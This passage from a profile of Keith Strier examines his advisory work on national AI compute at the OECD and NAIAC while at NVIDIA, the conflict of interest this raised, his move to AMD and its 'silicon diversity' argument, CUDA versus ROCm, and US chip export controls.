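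- Give the State Department's new technology offices more money and staff.
- Create a Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States with allied countries, for at least $60 million over five years.

Most of this is conventional diplomacy. The committee expected the framework to help American companies comply with future rules in other markets. The chapter mentions a British study of domestic AI compute but does not call for national compute plans. The recommendation closest to Strier's OECD work is in the research chapter, where the committee supported a national AI research resource to give American researchers computing power and data.

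The climate proposal was closer to NVIDIA's business. The committee wanted countries to work together on "Earth-scale Digital Twins", computer simulations of the planet that need enormous computing power, and NVIDIA was developing one called Earth-2. Public advice and a company's plans can easily overlap in this way. The overlap doesn't show that Strier inserted a product pitch, because the committee also warned about the electricity and water that such systems consume, and all its members agreed to the report.

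It is unclear how Strier's term ended. NAIAC's *Year Two Insights Report* (2024) still lists him as a member from NVIDIA, and he moved to AMD that September. A full term would have lasted until spring 2025. The committee was still working in January 2025, when it approved a draft report for President Trump, according to MeriTalk.

Strier has had two other advisory posts, both thinly documented. The OECD event biography says he was the only non-Australian appointed to the AI at Scale think tank of Australia's National AI Centre. The Org lists him as co-chair of the Commonwealth AI Consortium.

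### The conflict of interest

Strier was a vice president at NVIDIA when he helped write the questions governments would use to decide whether they had enough compute, and NVIDIA makes more money when they decide they have too little. Landon Davidson, another NVIDIA employee, was also in the expert group. The conflict of interest remained even though readers could see it from the OECD's list of everyone's employers.

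One reply is that Strier shared the chair, by 2023 with Clark, from Anthropic, and Tamsin Heath, a British government official. Heath is the stronger counterweight, because governments pay for the hardware. Anthropic buys compute rather than selling chips, but as an AI company it may have its own reasons for wanting governments to treat compute as strategic.

The group's wider membership was only a partial safeguard against bias. Intel, IBM, Lenovo, Amazon and Microsoft all had people in the group. They could be expected to object if the blueprint favoured NVIDIA over its competitors, but had little reason to object if it encouraged spending on compute in general. AMD, which the OECD had planned to invite, was not on the membership list in February 2023.

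The OECD's staff also controlled the text. Celine Caira, an OECD analyst, led the drafting, with contributions from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and an OECD committee approved it. Seoul Speakers therefore overstates Strier's role when it says he "led the development" of the blueprint. But the staff did keep his questions and headings, or had perhaps worked them out with him, and deciding what to ask is a large part of the influence an advisory group can have.

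The blueprint has no count of the GPUs sold in each country, though NVIDIA could have estimated this better than anyone. Defenders could also say that the OECD needed the industry because only the companies know how many chips they sell and where, but this argument is weaker because the companies didn't hand over the figures.

Still, the blueprint tells governments to consider renting, and to look for efficiency gains that would reduce the hardware they need, so it doesn't read like a sales document. One of its examples of such gains is work by MIT researchers and the start-up MosaicML, who trained some models up to seven times faster by changing the algorithms.

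Any bias is in the premise that a country benefits economically from having more compute of its own. The OECD says that having enough compute is "critical to capturing AI's full economic potential", but it doesn't estimate how much richer more domestic compute makes a country. NVIDIA's case for sovereign AI also lacks such an estimate. Perset had wanted a measure that would let economists study this, but the blueprint was published without one. A group with more economists and fewer suppliers might have started by developing that measure.

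### Severe risks from AI

Strier appears to have said almost nothing in public about catastrophic risks from AI, either while he held these posts or since. NAIAC made collective statements on the subject, but they should not be read as his own. The committee warned in its first report that the text did not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion.

That report does mention the subject in its chapter on international cooperation, which was the area of Strier's working group. It says agreements between countries create an opportunity to reduce "direct and existential risks of harm", but doesn't say what those risks are or how the agreements would reduce them.

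NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement issued in October, says that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing harms or crowd out discussion of its benefits. It takes no position on how likely an existential catastrophe is. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), a longer document from the same month, came out of a public hearing by a different working group, on AI futures. It covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of superintelligent AI acting against human values, and notes that experts disagree about these risks. It also lists safeguards that experts had suggested, including "kill switches" and licences for certain AI systems.

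NAIAC's *AI Safety* followed in May 2024. The committee described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", but it wanted the government's new AI Safety Institute to study long-term dangers as well as present harms such as discrimination. Strier is listed as a member but not as one of the six contributors. A quorum approved the document, but that doesn't show whether he voted for it.

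Since leaving EY, Strier's writing on the harms of AI has mostly been about unequal access to compute and compute's harm to the environment. In November 2022 he co-wrote an OECD article, *Can AI help save the planet?*, on how AI computing both helps and harms the environment.

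## AMD: the case for more than one chip supplier

On 3 September 2024 AMD announced that Strier had joined as senior vice president of global AI markets, reporting to Mark Papermaster, its chief technology officer. His duties were to expand AMD's "AI vision", develop its "ecosystem capabilities", and speed up strategic AI deals with governments and companies around the world (AMD, 2024). The first two are vague, but the third is close to his old job at NVIDIA, with more private customers.

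Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said Strier would bring an "extensive network of relationships" and a record as "a trusted advisor to countries and companies", and that these would help AMD sell its products. AMD also said he still sat on NAIAC, the US advisory committee, so the move did not immediately end his term.

Strier said that his mission had been to unlock AI's potential since he contributed to "the first national AI plans in 2017", and that he wanted to make AI "more accessible and inclusive". The date is puzzling because his best-documented government work, in Estonia, began in 2018. Canada and a few other countries published AI plans in 2017, so he may have advised one of them, but he didn't name a country.

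Strier discussed his reasons for leaving NVIDIA on the Beyond CUDA podcast, whose episode notes summarise them as "Move to AMD to scale AI infra". This explains little, because NVIDIA was supplying far more AI infrastructure than AMD. The notes also mention a "GPU divide", so he may have thought that governments could not get enough GPUs from one company and that a second would increase the supply. There were probably ordinary reasons too, as he rose from vice president to senior vice president, and AMD had more to gain from his contacts because it had fewer government customers for its AI chips.

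Strier appears to still have the same job. An April 2026 episode of the NatSec Tech podcast, *Keith Strier on AI Sovereignty, Resiliency, & What's Next*, introduced him as AMD's "Senior Vice President of Global Markets". The podcast probably just shortened his title by leaving out "AI", since AMD's biography of him gives the full title and lists the same duties as in 2024.

### The argument for silicon diversity

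In early 2026, Strier told the GovCon Executive Leadership Summit, a meeting for US government contractors, "You do not want to lock in your future to one platform." According to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*, he called for "silicon diversity", or using chips from several suppliers, and for open designs that let a buyer combine different companies' products.

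The strongest argument for a second chip supplier is that it gives the buyer bargaining power. Suppose a government buys all its GPUs from one company. Its engineers learn that company's tools, the country's universities teach them, and researchers write software that only runs well on those chips. When the GPUs need replacing a few years later, changing supplier would mean rewriting the software and retraining the staff. The supplier can therefore charge more, or serve a bigger customer first when chips are scarce. If the government has a second supplier and software that runs on both companies' chips, it can place its next order elsewhere. Having two suppliers also reduces the risk that a serious fault in one chip design affects every machine the government has bought.

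AMD built this idea into its definition of sovereignty. Its blog post *Open Ecosystems* (2025) defines digital sovereignty as the ability to make "independent technology choices without external constraints". AMD and NVIDIA each prefer a definition that favours their own sales. A country with a data centre full of NVIDIA chips can be sovereign by NVIDIA's definition, which is about producing AI with a country's own resources, but it may not be by AMD's, because it can't easily choose anything else.

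AMD also claims that open systems are easier to audit, cost less and make it easier for new companies to compete. It goes too far in saying that "no single entity should control any part of the AI stack", the layers of hardware and software an AI system needs, because AMD alone controls the design of its GPUs and isn't offering to give up that control.

Papermaster makes a more careful case in Computer Weekly's *AMD CTO*. He points out that no country has the whole chip supply chain within its borders, because it includes packaging, testing, chemicals and software as well as chip factories. He therefore advises governments to decide which parts they need to control directly and to use several suppliers, in different places, for the rest.

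Papermaster also says that AMD's technology can keep models and data encrypted while in use on shared machines, with the user holding the keys. If this works well, a hospital could protect its records on rented hardware, which would weaken one of the better reasons for a country to own its machines. Encryption would not stop the hardware's owner from cutting off the hospital's access.

AMD presented a session with Strier at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, on 8 January 2026, called "AI as Infrastructure: A New Competitive Frontier for Nations". The abstract on the CES website promised advice on "staking a claim in this new global land grab". The comparison is misleading because the supply of land is fixed and land keeps its value, whereas chip companies make more GPUs every year and old ones soon become obsolete. A government that waits may lose its place in the queue, but it will also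 get better chips. Urgency also works against silicon diversity, since a government in a hurry has less time to make its software work on two kinds of chip.

### CUDA and ROCm

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for splitting a job into pieces that a GPU can work on at the same time. It includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the GPU, and libraries of ready-made routines for common tasks such as multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA released it in 2007 and supports it only on its own GPUs.

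Most AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls NVIDIA's libraries for them and can call AMD's instead, so a simple program may need few changes to run on AMD chips. Code written by hand in CUDA to make a model faster is harder to move, as are the many smaller tools that their developers tested only on NVIDIA hardware. HotHardware's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Discusses NVIDIA Rivalry, AI Strategy And More* notes that people often cite CUDA's "perceived superiority" as a major reason for staying with NVIDIA.

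ROCm is AMD's alternative to NVIDIA's CUDA. AMD publishes most of the source code, so outsiders can inspect and change it. Its programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and AMD offers a tool that translates much CUDA code automatically. Programmers still have to test the translated code and often adjust it, because the two companies' chips organise memory and group calculations differently, and code that is fast on one can be slow on the other.

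ROCm is open software, but AMD develops it mainly for its own GPUs, so a government that moved everything from CUDA to ROCm could become dependent on AMD instead of NVIDIA. To stay free to switch, it would need to write its programs in a framework that both companies support and keep testing them on both kinds of chip. That takes staff time, which may be scarcer than money in a small country.

### Two figures from the speech

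Strier told the GovCon audience that all of the world's supercomputing capability was in just 34 countries. He probably took the number from the OECD blueprint, which counted 34 economies with a machine on the Top500 list in November 2022.

If that is the source, the figure was more than three years old and Strier overstated it. The Top500 lists only the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results. A country may have a supercomputer that is too slow for the list, and many companies and armed forces don't submit results.

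The figure also makes computing power seem more widely shared than it is. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power. A government therefore can't learn much about its position from having one machine on the Top500. Strier was right that computing power is concentrated, but a better number would have supported his point more strongly.

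He also predicted "10,000 times more compute capacity than we have today". This looks like a garbled version of a forecast from Su's CES keynote that January. She said the world had about 100 zettaflops of AI computing capacity and would need more than 10 yottaflops within five years. A zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations per second, and a yottaflop is a thousand times that, so Su was forecasting a hundredfold increase. She did mention a factor of 10,000, but she was comparing with 2022, when capacity was about one zettaflop.

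Strier counted from "today", which made his increase 100 times larger than Su's. At Su's rate of growth, a 10,000-fold increase from 2026 would take ten years. Even a hundredfold increase would require a great deal of electricity, and Strier told the audience that countries would have to invest in energy as well as chips.

He also said that AI could compress scientific discovery "from 20 years to two years, from 18 months to 18 days", and concluded that "you have to build supercomputers". These would be tenfold and roughly thirtyfold speedups, but ExecutiveBiz reports no example of either. Like his earlier EY claim about 100 years of thinking in a day, the figures are therefore not useful as measurements.

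### What governments have bought from AMD

AMD has won several large public projects since Strier arrived. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with the US Department of Energy, worth about $1 billion in public and private money, to build two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

In Europe, AMD will supply the chips for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. The contract is worth $450 million, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*. Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*, puts it at €387.8 million and dates it to 31 August 2026, after a tender that opened in May 2025. The machine should have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI system and is due by the second half of 2027.

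LUMI-AI will use only AMD's GPUs and central processors, so its users will depend on one supplier. But Hart notes that other major European supercomputing projects rely heavily on NVIDIA. An all-AMD machine therefore makes Europe's computing as a whole more diverse, which is consistent with AMD's promotion of silicon diversity.

The Saudi project is larger. In May 2025 AMD and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said they would invest up to $10 billion over five years. The first AMD system there is now serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, HUMAIN and the networking company Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts of capacity from 2027 and reach up to one gigawatt by 2030. Companies often measure data centres by their power supply because electricity limits how many chips they can run.

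AMD plans to invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years, covering infrastructure, joint research and training, according to ServerNews' *AMD поддержит суверенный ИИ в Великобритании, инвестировав в ИИ-отрасль страны £2 млрд* (2026). The plan resembles NVIDIA's AI Nations programme.

These deals give some idea of AMD's business with governments, but they are poor evidence of Strier's own achievements. AMD chips powered the original LUMI and Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputers before he joined, so both customers knew the company well. The Saudi and British projects are closer to his work at NVIDIA, and he may have helped with them, though that is a guess based on his job description.

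### The second-largest seller

Silicon diversity is a convenient argument for AMD because, when one company dominates a market, using several suppliers mostly means buying from its largest competitor. SiliconANGLE's *AMD moves beyond challenger status in the race for AI platform leadership* (2026) reports that AMD spent years presenting itself as "the pragmatic second option". At its July 2026 event, AMD said it meant to lead the market. If it succeeds, the same argument will be a reason for governments to buy less from AMD.

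At that event AMD also showed a system that combines its processors, GPUs, networking and software in a single rack. A customer who buys the whole rack gets parts that work together, but also takes on some of the dependence on one supplier that Strier warns about. That dependence is smaller if the customer can later replace a part with another company's product.

Strier's change of employer makes the argument look even more convenient. Until 2024 he was selling NVIDIA's platform to governments, and some of them may depend on it partly because of his work. His 2021 essay with Saurabh Mishra had already recommended a mix of public, private and government clouds, but AMD benefits from extending that idea of diversity to chips.

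The reply is that competition helps buyers no matter who recommends it. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that customers want "a second source" and "negotiating leverage", and AMD's history supports this. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second supplier for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and AMD became one by making Intel's designs under licence. It was sensible for IBM to protect its supply this way, even though AMD profited.

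The comparison with Intel also exposes a weakness in Strier's argument. AMD's version of an Intel chip could run the same software, but its GPUs can't directly replace NVIDIA's, so a government that buys both has to support two systems. The United States or the European Union can afford this, but a country with a thousand GPUs might lose more in extra work and smaller bulk discounts than it gains from competition. It could still keep its software portable and invite both companies to bid, since a credible threat to switch can lower the price even if the government ends up buying only from NVIDIA. Strier's argument is therefore better as advice about software and tenders than as a reason to buy AMD chips.

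### Two suppliers under one government

Having a second American supplier does little to protect a country from US export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that controls technology exports, changed its rules on selling certain chips to China. It set limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth, and gave NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fell below them. Because the limits are based on performance rather than brand, a buyer cannot avoid them by switching between the two companies.

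The risk extends beyond China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes an exclusion for buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction.

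This exclusion is awkward for anyone selling sovereign AI, because the rule makes renting from an American company easier than owning the machines. An American cloud company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but a Malaysian company or the Malaysian government needs one.

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's former chief executive. But the rule also covers AMD's advanced chips, so a government that had bought from AMD to avoid depending on NVIDIA would still have faced the new restrictions.

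Permission to export chips can also be part of a diplomatic bargain. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips to Qatar, which could afford them but needed Washington's approval. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's current term for "AI".

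Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both AMD and NVIDIA. Buying from both companies helps if one raises prices, designs a bad chip or runs short of stock, but it offers much less protection against a war or earthquake in Taiwan.

A country that wants to depend less on Washington has few good options for buying chips outside the United States. Buying Chinese chips would make it dependent on Beijing. Europe's best-known AI company, Mistral, is building its own data centres to give customers more control, but Fortune (2026) described chips as "a missing piece of the sovereign AI puzzle". Timothée Lacroix, a Mistral co-founder, said it was a bit too early for the company to think about designing its own chips.
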